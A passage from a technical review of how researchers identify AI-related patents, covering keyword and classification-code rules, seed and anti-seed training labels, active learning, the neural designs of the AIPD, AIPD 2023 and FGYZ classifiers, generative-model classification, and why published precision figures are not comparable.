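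A rule can also cover many countries at once, whereas the AIPD covers only the United States. Liu and colleagues ran their query on a database of more than 100 million documents from over 95 patent authorities and found 383,168 AI patent families. Worldwide searches involve a trade-off between the IPC, which more countries use, and the CPC, which has more detailed codes.

Rules are in principle easy to repeat exactly, but the data and the search software can also affect the results. When Toole and colleagues reran Cockburn and colleagues' query for the same years, they found 15,004 patents, 10% more than the original 13,615.

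Some researchers value precision over recall, and Pairolero and colleagues cite Grashof and Kopka (2023) as an example. *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, a study of EU countries, used the UK office's search because the office had deliberately narrowed it to patents very likely to concern AI. A narrow search suits a study that needs clear cases, but not one that measures how far AI has spread into farming or manufacturing, where such a search is most likely to miss patents.

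The case for rules may weaken as classifiers improve. Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, found substantial limitations in commonly used methods, and their own trained models did much better. But rules can still reduce the number of patents a model has to classify. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation*, published in 2025, used keywords and IPC codes to filter nearly 100 million patent records before applying language models. A broad query suits this first step because the model can reject false matches later but cannot recover patents that the query missed.

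## Assembling the labelled examples a classifier learns from

A keyword search needs a list of terms, but a trained classifier needs documents already labelled "AI" or "not AI". Some researchers have labelled patents by reading them. D'Alessandro describes a study by Miric and colleagues with 4,000 hand-labelled documents, and one on automation by Mann and Püttmann with 560.

Labelling patents by reading them is slow. Students working with Erana and Finlayson took about 50 hours to label 1,149 patents as AI or not AI. At that speed, labelling the 120,000 negative examples behind the original AIPD would have taken more than 5,000 hours. Toole and colleagues instead produced their training labels with search queries and random sampling, so nobody had read most of the documents their classifiers learned from.

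### Choosing the positive examples

Abood and Feltenberger, who worked at Google, wanted an inexpensive way to find every patent on a topic, and introduced the procedure in *Automated patent landscaping* (2018). A person picks a seed set, usually of about a thousand patents. Software then finds documents that may be related to the seeds, and the negative examples come from the rest.

Abood and Feltenberger warn that errors in the seed set spread to the final list and grow. The seeds also have to cover the whole topic. A seed set for mobile phones, for example, should include patents on screens, antennas and housings, or the classifier will tend to miss such patents.

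Toole and colleagues picked seeds with a search query for each of the eight subfields, not by hand. In general, a document became a seed only if four classification systems all placed it in the subfield: the CPC, the IPC, the older US classification and the Derwent World Patent Index, a commercial database. This reduces false matches, because one odd code is not enough to make a document a seed. The query for AI hardware departed furthest from this rule. Out of 11.7 million documents, the queries returned 959 seeds for machine learning, 763 for speech and 2,659 for AI hardware.

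Such a strict rule probably makes the seeds too alike. The apple grader from the earlier sections would not become a machine learning seed, because its examiner filed it under sorting and image inspection. Other patents that use AI as one part of a larger machine are probably scarce among the seeds too, although the AIPD is meant to find them.

### Choosing the negative examples

The next steps set aside every document that might be related to the seeds, so that none of them becomes a negative example:

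1. Take the seeds and the other members of their patent families. Add every document that cites them or that they cite, along with the families of those documents.
2. Add every document with a CPC code that is at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among all patents. Steps 1 and 2 together produce the "Level 1" expansion.
3. Add the documents that cite Level 1 documents or that they cite, again with their families. This is "Level 2".
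4. Draw 15,000 documents at random from everything else. These are the anti-seeds.

The 50-times rule excludes codes that are common across all patents. For example, a neural network code that appeared on 30% of the seeds and 0.2% of all patents would qualify, because it would be 150 times as common among the seeds. A general computing code that appeared on 90% of the seeds and 15% of all patents would be only six times as common among the seeds, so it would be excluded. No code found on more than 2% of all patents can qualify, because its share of the seeds can't exceed 100%. Abood and Feltenberger also suggest requiring a code to appear on at least 5% of the seeds, which stops a few unusual seeds from bringing in a whole class of patents.

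The table shows the result for machine learning. The last column gives the share of each group that the finished classifier labelled as machine learning.

| Group | Documents | Labelled machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seeds | 959 | 96.1% |
| Level 1 | 61,079 | 41.8% |
| Level 2 | 470,598 | 7.9% |
| Anti-seeds | 15,000 | 0.4% |
| All other documents | 11,176,348 | 0.8% |

The share falls steeply from the seeds to Level 2, which suggests that citations and codes are a reasonable guide to subject matter. But some of the fall would happen anyway, because the classifier learned from the two extremes and used citations as an input.

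If the apple-grader patent had no citation links to patents near the seeds and no qualifying code, it would be among the documents left over at step 4. It would then have about a 1 in 750 chance of becoming an anti-seed. If it were chosen, the classifier would be trained to treat fitting weights to a training data set as not machine learning. One such error among 15,000 would hardly matter, but if the seeds leave out a whole type of AI patent, many patents of that type could become anti-seeds.

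### How many of the labels were right

Toole and colleagues assumed the seeds and anti-seeds were "gold standards", then had patent examiners check a sample of 216 from each. Pairolero and colleagues put the accuracy of both at around 92%.

This check covered less than half a percent of the training documents. It also pooled the eight subfields, so a seed counted as correct if it contained any kind of AI. A speech seed that was about translating text would pass, so fewer than 92% of the seeds may have been right for their own subfield. More of the anti-seeds may have been right than the check suggests, because a computer vision patent contains AI but is still a good negative example for speech.

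Even so, an 8% error rate is high for the anti-seeds. Examiners found AI in 11% of the test documents described in the previous section, which came from outside the training examples. If they judged the anti-seeds by the same standard, documents chosen for being far from AI were only slightly less likely to contain it than the test documents. The samples are small, so the real difference could be larger.

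After training, the AI hardware classifier labelled 20% of the seeds it had learned from as not AI hardware. The figure was about the same for evolutionary computation, but below 5% for each of the other six subfields. Classifiers usually fit their training data closely, so the AI hardware seeds may have had little in common.

### Why easy negatives are a problem

A larger problem is that the anti-seeds are too easy to classify. They are a random sample of patents far from machine learning, such as those on drugs or door hinges, which almost any classifier can distinguish from patents on neural networks. The doubtful cases are mostly in Level 1 and Level 2, which for machine learning contain more than 530,000 documents. None of these served as training examples, so the classifier has to judge doubtful cases after training only on clear ones.

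A classifier trained this way can learn to recognise the broad field its seeds come from rather than the specific topic. Abood and Feltenberger tested one version of their method on 60 topics, and it did worst on car infotainment. The classifier often accepted car patents that had nothing to do with infotainment, apparently because it had learned to recognise cars. An AI classifier could make a similar mistake. Nearly every machine learning seed describes a computer that processes data, and many anti-seeds don't, so the classifier could do well in training partly by recognising data processing. It might then accept the simpler apple grader, which follows a fixed rule and learns nothing.

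Abood and Feltenberger acknowledged that they had little training data in "the middle", but considered this acceptable because they used the classifier mainly to remove clearly unrelated documents from Levels 1 and 2. A patent therefore had to be linked to the seeds and also pass the classifier. They warned that applying the classifier to all patents would find more of the relevant ones but lose this double check.

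Toole and colleagues applied their classifiers to all patents. Of the documents they labelled as machine learning, 57% came from outside the seeds and both expansions, so those labels depend on the classifier alone.

### Having people label the doubtful cases

Erana and Finlayson suspected that a classifier could learn little from the seeds and anti-seeds about the boundary between AI and non-AI documents, so they collected examples from near that boundary. They used active learning, in which software picks the documents with the least certain classifications and people label them.

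The first step was to train a simple classifier on the words in the titles and abstracts of 938 documents. These were seeds, anti-seeds and a small set of borderline patents that two researchers had labelled. The classifier then scored about two million patents, and students read and labelled the ones with the most uncertain scores. After every ten new labels, the software retrained the classifier and chose the next patents to read.

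The students labelled 395 of the 1,149 patents as AI and the other 754 as not AI. Erana and Finlayson called these patents "hard" examples and the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds "easy" ones. They rebuilt several earlier classifiers and tested them on both kinds. The USPTO's original design had an F1 score of 0.82 on the easy examples and 0.62 on the hard ones. Erana and Finlayson concluded that testing only on seeds and anti-seeds gives a misleading view of how well a classifier works.

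The experiment shows that borderline patents remain difficult even for classifiers that have seen others like them. It does not show how much the hard examples improve a classifier, because every classifier in the comparison learned from a mixture of easy and hard examples.

Erana and Finlayson also found that a small training set can work well if it includes hard examples. Their best design reached an F1 score of 0.75 with 24 labelled patents and 0.86 with 400. The first figure is very rough, since each round of testing used only about five patents. Half the patents in these tests were AI patents, a far higher share than in a real collection.

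### What the AIPD 2023 added

Pairolero and colleagues kept the original seeds and anti-seeds and added three groups of documents:

- **Boundary documents.** These are 1,147 documents that students labelled through active learning, probably almost the same set that Erana and Finlayson describe. About 90% are from 2018, and none is more recent.
- **Examiner-labelled documents.** These come from the 800 documents that examiners had read to evaluate the original AIPD. Pairolero and colleagues used a document for a subfield only if both examiners agreed on its label.
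- **Recent seeds.** New queries found documents published from 2019 to 2023. These increased each seed set by only 10%, except in evolutionary computation, where Pairolero and colleagues added every document found because there were so few seeds.

The new groups were tiny beside the anti-seeds, so Pairolero and colleagues gave their documents more weight in training. A document with a weight of 10 has as much influence as ten documents with a weight of 1. These are the figures for machine learning:

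| Group | Documents | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seeds | 1,045 | 14.3 | 14,944 |
| Anti-seeds | 14,957 | 1.0 | 14,957 |
| Boundary, machine learning | 31 | 482.5 | 14,958 |
| Boundary, not machine learning | 1,116 | 13.4 | 14,954 |
| Examiner-labelled, machine learning | 103 | 145.2 | 14,956 |
| Examiner-labelled, not machine learning | 598 | 25.0 | 14,950 |

Without weights, the anti-seeds would make up 84% of the training set. With them, each group has about a sixth of the influence.

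The weights give a few labels a lot of influence. A student's mistake in labelling one of the 31 positive boundary documents would count as much as 482 anti-seeds. Speech and natural language processing had only 19 such documents each. The weights also give positive examples half of the total influence, although the USPTO's earlier classifier found machine learning in only 1.3% of US patent documents. A classifier trained on such a mixture tends to score ordinary documents too high, which affects the choice of threshold.

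The boundary documents also fit some subfields better than others. Erana and Finlayson's software looked for patents near the boundary between AI and everything else, not near the boundary of each subfield, and all eight classifiers in the AIPD 2023 use the same 1,147 documents. Of these, 287 are positive examples for planning and control, but only 31 are for machine learning. Many of the 1,116 negative examples for machine learning may therefore be far from its boundary, and some probably contain another kind of AI. Running active learning separately for each subfield would fix this, but people would have to label far more documents.

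Using only the documents on which both examiners agreed has a similar drawback. It makes the labels more reliable, but it removes about 100 of the 800 machine learning documents. The removed documents are probably close to the boundary that the classifier needs to learn, because the two examiners disagreed on them.

The training set also contains little recent material. The 10% limit allowed fewer than 100 new machine learning seeds for 2019 to 2023, when large language models spread. Some of the examiner-labelled documents may help, but the set still has few examples of how applicants describe the newest systems.

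Pairolero and colleagues point out that active learning is limited by how consistently people can label borderline documents. Students labelled some of their training documents and examiners labelled others, and the two groups may have judged borderline cases differently. Pairolero and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the AIPD 2023's weak results on AI hardware.

Fang and colleagues trained the FGYZ classifier on these labels too. Their language model may capture the meaning of patent text better than the AIPD's classifiers do, but any errors and gaps in the labels could still affect its results.

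### Seeds from weighted phrases

D'Alessandro kept the expansion and the random anti-seeds but found his seeds with keywords instead of classification codes. He began with 35 terms, which retrieved about 2.4 million scientific publications from 1990 to 2023. He then chose 221 phrases, using software to map which phrases appeared together in the publications' titles and abstracts. He weighted each one 0.5, 0.75 or 1 according to how specific it was to its field, using ChatGPT as an additional check. For example, "machine learning" has a weight of 1, "feature extraction" 0.75 and "data mining" 0.5.

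A patent's score is the sum of the weights of the different phrases in its title and abstract. To become a seed, the patent needs at least one phrase with a weight of 1. It must also repeat itself:

- If its score is 2 or more, the total number of mentions must exceed the number of different phrases.
- If its score is below 2, the total number of mentions must exceed the number of different phrases by at least three.

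One of his seeds covers a system for interfacing with biological tissue. Its abstract contains two of the phrases, "feature extraction" and "machine learning", which give it a score of 1.75. The two phrases appear five times in total, three more than the number of different phrases, so the patent just qualifies. The apple grader patent contains none of the phrases. Even if its abstract mentioned "machine learning" once, it would not qualify, because a patent with only that phrase needs four mentions.

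These rules matched 43,974 candidates for learning and symbolic systems and 67,214 for robotics and autonomous systems. D'Alessandro then removed near-duplicates, to keep almost identical texts from appearing in both the training and test data, and discarded ambiguous patents. This left 10,392 seeds for the first field and 11,387 for the second, several times as many as in any AIPD subfield. He drew 35,000 anti-seeds for each field.

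A larger seed set should contain more varied wording, but the rules favour patents that name AI techniques repeatedly in a short abstract. A patent for a fruit-grading machine that mentions a neural network once is unlikely to become a seed. D'Alessandro reports that many patents his classifiers later labelled as AI contain none of the listed phrases. The classifiers therefore learned more than the list, although this doesn't show that the extra patents are really AI.

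He also acknowledges that his training data contain few patents from the "gray area" between AI and other technologies. The expansion worsens this shortage, because Level 1 includes patents that contain a listed phrase but don't qualify as seeds. Many of these are probably borderline cases, and the method excludes them from both the positive and the negative examples.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

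All the methods that use anti-seeds assume that a patent far from the seeds is not AI. Positive-unlabelled learning methods avoid this assumption. They start with known positive examples and treat all other documents as unlabelled, allowing for the possibility that some are unidentified positives.

In one simple version, a classifier first learns to separate the known AI patents from the unlabelled ones. Suppose the known patents are a random fifth of all AI patents. A new patent that is certainly AI then has only a one in five chance of being among the known ones, so an ideal classifier gives it a score of 0.2. Dividing the score by the share of AI patents that are already known gives the probability that the patent is AI:

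probability of AI = score / share of AI patents already known

Here that is 0.2 / 0.2, or 1. A patent with a score of 0.1 has a 50% chance of being AI.

The correction works only if the known patents are a random sample of all AI patents. Seeds usually aren't, because researchers choose patents that are obviously about AI. An AI patent written like the apple grader is much less likely to be a seed than one titled "Neural network training method", so its score would be too low even after the correction.

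Wu and colleagues drew on positive-unlabelled learning to build a method that refines training labels using CPC codes. They trained a range of classifiers on the refined labels, from standard machine learning models to language models, and report that these did better than the USPTO's. CPC codes provide evidence independent of the applicant's wording, but they could be a weak guide for patents like the apple grader, whose codes contain little information about AI.

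Wu and colleagues have released their training data and code, along with AIPat, a dataset of predictions for individual patents that they plan to keep updating. Other researchers can therefore check a sample of the refined labels against their own definition of AI.

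## Training a classifier on abstracts and claims

Once researchers have labelled examples, they can train a neural network to predict a score from a patent's text. Neural networks work on numbers, so every design converts the words into numbers and then combines these into a single score. During training, software compares the scores with the labels (1 for AI, 0 for not AI) and adjusts the network to bring the scores closer to the labels.

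The original AIPD, the AIPD 2023 and the FGYZ classifier each do this differently. This sentence from the abstract of the invented apple grader patent can illustrate the differences: "A processor grades each apple using weights fitted to a training data set of photographs that inspectors have graded by hand."

### The original AIPD: one fixed vector per word

The original AIPD is now mainly of historical interest, but the AIPD 2023 kept much of its structure. For the original, Toole and colleagues first used software to convert the text to lower case and remove symbols and formulas. They then used Word2Vec, a method from 2013, to turn each word that appeared at least ten times into a vector, a list of 300 numbers. They produced these vectors by training a small network to predict each word in a patent from its neighbours, up to ten on each side in abstracts and up to five in claims. Words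 that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "apple" probably ends up close to "pear".

Word2Vec gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, which blends the word's different meanings. In the apple grader's abstract, "weights" means adjustable numbers in a model, but in most patents on fruit sorting the word probably refers to how heavy the fruit is.

The next stage can partly make up for this, because it processes the words in order. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which keeps a running list of numbers as its memory and updates each one at every word:

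new memory = keep × old memory + write × new information

The network calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, "keep" and "write", from the current word and the words before it. If the old memory is 0.5, the new information is 1, "keep" is 0.9 and "write" is 0.4, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. The phrase "fitted to a training data set" can therefore change what the network retains from "weights". After the last word, 300 numbers represent the whole abstract. A second LSTM network does the same for the claims.

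A third network handled citations. Its input was a vector with one position for each of 50,000 listed patents, set to 1 if the document had a citation link to that patent and 0 otherwise. The network reduced this vector to 64 numbers. According to Mondaq's *Using AI to Track AI Patents at the USPTO*, the classifier joined the three networks' results into a list of 664 numbers (300 + 300 + 64), and further layers turned these into one score.

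### The AIPD 2023: vectors that depend on context

For the AIPD 2023, Pairolero and colleagues replaced Word2Vec with BERT for Patents, a language model that Google researchers trained on about 100 million patents and related documents. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so even a rare word gets a vector. It then adjusts each token's vector using the other tokens in the passage, so "weights" beside "training data set" gets a different vector from "weights" beside "kilograms". Pairolero and colleagues fed the adjusted vectors, which have 1,024 numbers each, into LSTM networks much like the original ones.

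Erana and Finlayson had tested a similar change on their mixture of easy and hard examples. The F1 score was 0.68 with Word2Vec and 0.77 with BERT for Patents. The BERT for Patents version also used only the first 512 tokens of the claims instead of all of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new vectors.

Pairolero and colleagues also dropped the citation network, mainly because its list of cited patents was too short. The patents in their training data cite 760,564 different US patents, and the list of 50,000 covers less than 7% of them. For a patent like the apple grader, the citation vector might well be all zeros. A longer list would have covered more citations but made the network more complicated.

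The experimental case for dropping citations is weaker. Erana and Finlayson write that removing them improved Abood and Feltenberger's design, but their results for the USPTO's version are mixed. Its F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 without citations, though the results without citations varied so much between rounds of testing that this drop means little. On hard negative examples held back from training, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.86 without citations.

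Erana and Finlayson also represented citations more compactly, by counting the CPC codes of the patents that each document cites. Two documents citing different patents on neural networks, for example, would still have similar counts if the cited patents shared codes. Pairolero and colleagues call this approach promising, although in the experiment it added nothing to a model that already used the abstract and claims.

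### FGYZ: training the language model too

In the AIPD 2023, BERT for Patents stays fixed, and training changes only the layers after it. Fang and colleagues instead fine-tune the language model, meaning that training changes the model itself. They start with PatentSBERTa, which has 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its developers had already trained it to represent patent text and predict CPC codes.

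PatentSBERTa turns a whole text into one vector of 768 numbers, so the design needs no LSTM network. A small classification head converts this vector into two outputs, one for "AI" and one for "not AI". Fang and colleagues allowed the head up to three intermediate layers but gave its size as roughly 1,500 parameters. That matches a head with no intermediate layers, which would have 1,538 parameters (768 × 2 weights and 2 constants). Almost all the trainable parameters are therefore in the language model.

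The two outputs can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Here k is 1 for "AI" and 2 for "not AI", zₖ is the output for class k, pₖ is the score for that class, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The predicted score for a patent is p₁.

Suppose the machine learning model gives the apple grader outputs of 2 for "AI" and −1 for "not AI". These are invented numbers, but the calculation is the real one:

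p₁ = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37) = 0.95

The result depends only on the difference between the outputs. Outputs of 5 and 2 would also give 0.95, and equal outputs would give 0.5. Fang and colleagues choose the class with the larger output, which is therefore the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. Fang and colleagues use cross-entropy, averaged over a small batch of documents:

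loss = −(1/B) × Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ × ln(pᵢₖ)

B is the number of documents in the batch, here 32, and i identifies a document. The label yᵢₖ is 1 if document i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, pᵢₖ is the model's score for that class, and ln is the natural logarithm. Σ is the sum, first over the two classes and then over the documents. Because yᵢₖ is 0 for the wrong class, each document contributes only −ln of the score for its correct class. Fang and colleagues also add a penalty for large parameter values, which makes the model less likely to fit the training examples too closely.

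The apple grader adds −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to the loss if its label is "AI", and −ln(0.05), or about 3, if its label is "not AI". The second value is about 60 times the first, so a confident score that conflicts with the label strongly influences training. This is useful when the label is right, but if the apple grader had become an anti-seed by mistake, training would push the model strongly toward the wrong classification.

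After each batch, software changes the parameters to reduce the loss. Fang and colleagues trained the model on only 1,424 documents, 285 of them positive. This would be far too few to train 109 million parameters from scratch, but PatentSBERTa had already been trained on patent text. The parameter changes are very small, and smallest in the early batches, so that they don't erase what the model learned earlier.

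### Abstract alone, or claims as well

Earlier researchers trained models to predict patents' classification codes from different parts of the patent text. Among the studies that Shomee, Wang and colleagues (2024) list in *A Comprehensive Survey on AI-based Methods for Patents*, two used only claims, two used only descriptions and one used titles and abstracts.

The USPTO added patent claims to Abood and Feltenberger's design to better identify AI within an invention's technical and legal scope, according to the dataset description reposted in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset*. This is a good reason, because an abstract can omit a feature that the claims cover.

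However, BERT for Patents can process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, which Erana and Finlayson note is too short for most sets of claims. Software can process a longer text in pieces, but the AIPD 2023 probably doesn't. Pairolero and colleagues report that the vectors for the claims of 1,000 documents took up about 2 gigabytes. At four bytes per number, that is almost exactly what 512 tokens per document would need. If the rest of the text is dropped, the classifier would miss a trained model that first appears in claim 18 of a long patent.

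The loss from truncating the text may be small on average. With 400 training examples, Erana and Finlayson's models had an F1 score of 0.85 when they used all the claims and 0.86 when they used the first 512 tokens. With 48 examples, the scores were 0.80 with all the claims and 0.74 with the first 512 tokens. Adding the first 512 tokens of the description did not change the overall score in their main test.

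In their appendix, Fang and colleagues describe their input as abstracts in one passage and as abstracts and claims in another. Anyone who wants to reproduce their scores would first need to find out which they used, since the same patent could get a different score with its claims included.

### One model per subfield, or one for all

All three designs use a separate yes-or-no model for each subfield. A single softmax over the eight subfields wouldn't work, because its scores must add up to 1. A voice assistant patent that belongs in speech, language processing and machine learning couldn't score above about 0.33 in all three.

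Training a separate model for each subfield makes it possible to use whatever labels that subfield has. A single model with eight independent outputs, each a score between 0 and 1, would share most of its structure across subfields, which might help the ones with few examples. But the seeds and anti-seeds don't provide enough labels to train it. A speech seed has a label for speech, but nobody has checked whether it also involves machine learning, and treating the missing label as "no" would add errors.

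Using a separate model for each subfield takes more computation when training changes the language model. The FGYZ classifier has a different version of PatentSBERTa for each subfield, so scoring a patent in all eight means running eight language models. In the AIPD 2023, BERT for Patents runs once per document, and all eight classifiers use the same vectors.

### When to stop training

An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. In the first few epochs, a classifier usually improves on both the training examples and new documents. If training goes on too long, the classifier starts to fit accidental details, such as phrases that one company often uses, and gets worse on new documents. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled examples and use them to decide when to stop training.

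Pairolero and colleagues trained each AIPD 2023 model five times for up to 40 epochs, holding back a fifth of the examples each time. They averaged the F1 score across the five runs and chose roughly the epoch where the average peaked, between 25 and 32 depending on the subfield. They then trained the final models on all the examples for that many epochs, which left no held-back examples for testing those models.

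Fang and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs, stopping early if three in a row brought no improvement. They report in one part of their appendix that they kept the version with the lowest loss on the held-back examples, and in another that they monitored accuracy. These rules can pick different versions. If the score of a true AI patent rises from 0.51 to 0.99, accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change, but the patent's contribution to the loss falls from 0.67 to 0.01. Accuracy also doesn't depend on how confident a wrong answer is, so a version chosen for its accuracy may have more extreme scores. This matters to anyone who uses the scores themselves and not just the labels.

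### What it costs to run

Training the AIPD 2023 models was quick compared with using them. Pairolero and colleagues had a server with 112 processors, about 1.5 terabytes of memory and eight graphics processing units (GPUs), which are well suited to neural networks. They trained the models on only the ordinary processors because the training data were so large. Each of the eight models took about 1.3 hours to train, for a total of 10.6 hours.

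Scoring the 15.4 million documents took about 11 days of nearly continuous processing on up to four GPUs. One GPU needed about 24 hours for 400,000 documents, or roughly 0.2 seconds each. Much of the time went into converting text to vectors. The vector files were too large to keep, so rescoring the documents with improved classifiers would require repeating the conversion. Pairolero and colleagues suggest a simpler design that uses one summary vector per text instead of one per token, as PatentSBERTa already does.

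A method that needs much less computing can do as well if there are enough labels. Erana and Finlayson compared their neural networks with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which used only weighted word counts from the abstract and claims. On their full set of 1,580 examples, the support vector machine had an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.77 for the network that combined BERT for Patents with the same parts of the patent. With only 24 training examples, the network did better, scoring 0.73 against 0.61. A research team with over a thousand good labels might gain little from a larger model, at least on documents like these.

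### Asking a generative model

Researchers can classify patents without training a classifier by giving a generative language model a definition of AI and a patent's abstract, then asking whether the patent fits the definition. This is appealing for subfields such as evolutionary computation, which has a clear definition but few labelled examples.

Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) compared generative models with encoders, models such as BERT and PatentSBERTa that turn text into vectors, in *Large Language Models for Patent Classification*. Each model used a patent's title and abstract to assign CPC subclasses, such as G06F for digital data processing, so the task was general patent classification rather than finding AI patents. They trained the encoders on about 50,000 US patents from 2006 to 2017 and tested all the models on 10,000 patents from 2019.

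The four generative models were fairly small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and had downloadable weights. Emer and colleagues tried prompts that contained only instructions, prompts that added a few solved examples, and prompts that limited the choice to the 20 subclasses whose official definitions were closest to the patent's text. They also fine-tuned the best model, Qwen 2.5, by training a small set of added parameters.

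The table shows the three encoders and some of the results for Qwen. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common subclasses dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual subclasses, so a rare subclass counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Minutes for 10,000 patents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciBERT (trained on scientific text) | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1 |
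| PatentSBERTa | 0.33 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Qwen, instructions only | 0.28 | 0.13 | 65 |
| Qwen, choice of 20 subclasses | 0.22 | 0.16 | 29 |
| Qwen, solved examples | 0.21 | 0.10 | 87 |
| Qwen, solved examples, fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.13 | 40 |

The encoders did better overall, but the generative models did better on rare subclasses. One test patent covered a "firework battery", a set of firework tubes joined by hinges. SciBERT assigned it to electrical batteries, among other subclasses, while Qwen correctly chose the subclass for explosive charges, which applies to only 0.17% of patents. Fine-tuning Qwen helped slightly with some prompts and hurt with others. When the prompt contained only instructions, fine-tuning cut the micro-F1 score from 0.28 to 0.15.

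The set-up may exaggerate the generative models' advantage on rare subclasses. Emer and colleagues chose the encoders' thresholds to maximise micro-F1, which gives little weight to rare subclasses, but they told the generative models in the prompts that missing a relevant subclass was worse than including a marginal one. With lower thresholds for rare subclasses, the encoders might have found more of them.

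Fang and colleagues chose PatentSBERTa for the FGYZ classifier because they expected a model trained on patents to do better than a general one, but here it ranked last among the encoders, behind ordinary BERT. This doesn't show that PatentSBERTa was the wrong choice for AI patents, because the task here was to choose among hundreds of subclasses, while the FGYZ classifier answers one yes-or-no question. It does suggest testing other encoders on the same labels before assuming that PatentSBERTa was the best one.

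Emer and colleagues found that the encoders were roughly 15 to 250 times faster than the generative models and used 20 to 200 times less energy. At the speeds they measured, SciBERT would take about a day and a half to process as many documents as the AIPD 2023 contains, while Qwen, given only instructions, would take about 70 days. Including the claims would increase both times.

All four generative models date from 2023 or 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The accuracy gap could now be much smaller, or even reversed, though running a larger model on every patent may cost even more. Emer and colleagues recommend using an encoder for routine cases and a generative model for difficult ones. For AI patents, that could mean using the generative model only for documents that the encoder gives middling scores, but this would not catch the encoder's confident mistakes.

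Pairolero and colleagues raise a different concern, that a researcher who writes a definition of AI into the prompt cannot easily be sure the model applies it rather than a looser idea of AI from its training. The model may also apply the definition differently if the researcher labels some patents this year and others next year. Human reviewers have both problems too, but Pairolero and colleagues think the problems may be harder to solve with a generative model because it is difficult to find out why the model made a particular decision.

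## Testing a classifier and comparing published accuracy figures

Published precision figures for AI patent classifiers range from 40.5% for the original AIPD, measured by Toole and colleagues, to 97.0% for the FGYZ classifier, measured by Fang and colleagues. The two teams used very different test documents, though Fang and colleagues present the gap as an improvement in the classifier. The original AIPD classifier also reaches about 96% precision on documents like those in the FGYZ test.

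### The 368-document test

The 40.5% comes from the 368 examiner-labelled documents, all from outside the training examples, on which Toole and colleagues also tested two search rules. The classifier's full results are:

| | Examiners: AI | Examiners: not AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: AI | 15 | 22 | 37 |
| Classifier: not AI | 25 | 306 | 331 |
| Total | 40 | 328 | 368 |

The classifier has 40.5% precision, 37.5% recall and 87% accuracy, but Toole and colleagues show that labelling every document "not AI" would have been 89% accurate.

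These percentages come from few documents. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the standard Wilson method for proportions, are 26% to 57% for precision and 24% to 53% for recall. The test is too small to distinguish a mediocre classifier from a poor one, but it rules out precision near 97% on documents like these.

The 368 documents also resemble the collection that researchers use. Pairolero and colleagues note that seeds and anti-seeds make up less than 1% of all US patent documents, so a purely random sample of 368 would have contained only three or four. The classifier labelled 10.1% of the sample as AI, close to the 10.8% it labelled in the whole collection.

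The test is lenient in one respect. Toole and colleagues lacked the staff to label enough documents for each subfield, so they compared only the overall "any AI" labels. A document counted as a success even if the classifier assigned it to speech and the examiners assigned it only to planning.

Fang and colleagues quote the 40.5% as the precision of the AIPD in general, but it applies to the 2021 release. The AIPD 2023 has no equivalent figure because Pairolero and colleagues used the examiners' labels to train it. In their trial runs, precision averaged 68% and recall 81% on the held-out examples across the eight subfields. Those examples included borderline documents, whereas the FGYZ test did not.

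### The FGYZ test

Fang and colleagues took seeds and anti-seeds for each subfield, trained on four fifths of them and tested on the remaining fifth. This gave 2,465 test cases, each of them one subfield model's decision about one document. The published scores imply these counts:

| | Seed | Anti-seed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: in the subfield | 449 | 14 | 463 |
| Classifier: not in the subfield | 43 | 1,959 | 2,002 |
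| Total | 492 | 1,973 | 2,465 |

Precision is 449 / 463, or 97.0%, and recall is 449 / 492, or 91.3%.

Toole and colleagues published how often each of the original AIPD's classifiers accepted its own seeds and anti-seeds, which makes a rough comparison possible. The machine learning classifier, for example, accepted 96.1% of its seeds and 0.4% of its anti-seeds. The FGYZ test had 71 machine learning seeds and 285 anti-seeds, so at those rates the original classifier would have accepted about 68 of the seeds and one anti-seed. Repeating this for every subfield and adding up the results gives the middle row of this table:

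| Classifier and test documents | True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGYZ, seeds and anti-seeds | 449 | 14 | 43 | 97% | 91% |
| Original AIPD, seeds and anti-seeds (calculated) | 448 | 17 | 44 | 96% | 91% |
| Original AIPD, examiner-labelled documents | 15 | 22 | 25 | 41% | 38% |

The calculation favors the original AIPD classifier, which was trained on these seeds and anti-seeds, whereas Fang and colleagues kept their test documents out of training. Even so, the original classifier's precision falls from 96% to 41% when only the test documents change, and Fang and colleagues compared that 41% with their own classifier's result on seeds and anti-seeds. The FGYZ classifier may well be better, but their comparison can't show how much of the gap between the two figures comes from the classifier.

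Most of the labels that Fang and colleagues describe as manual came from the USPTO's search queries and random sampling. A high score on this test mainly shows that the classifier can reproduce the query results.

Examiners found no AI in about 8% of the seeds they checked, so a classifier should not reproduce the seed labels perfectly. If the FGYZ test contains the same share of wrong seeds, a classifier that always agreed with the examiners could not have a measured recall above about 92%. The FGYZ classifier's recall is already 91.3%, so a much higher score would probably mean that it had learned the queries' mistakes.

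Two details of the procedure may also have raised the score a little. First, according to the paper's main text, Fang and colleagues used only the training documents to decide when to stop training, but according to the appendix, they used the held-out fifth. If the appendix is correct, the test documents influenced the choice of model. Second, they split the documents at random, which can put nearly identical patents from the same family in both the training and test sets unless someone removes the duplicates first.

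### Precision when AI is rare

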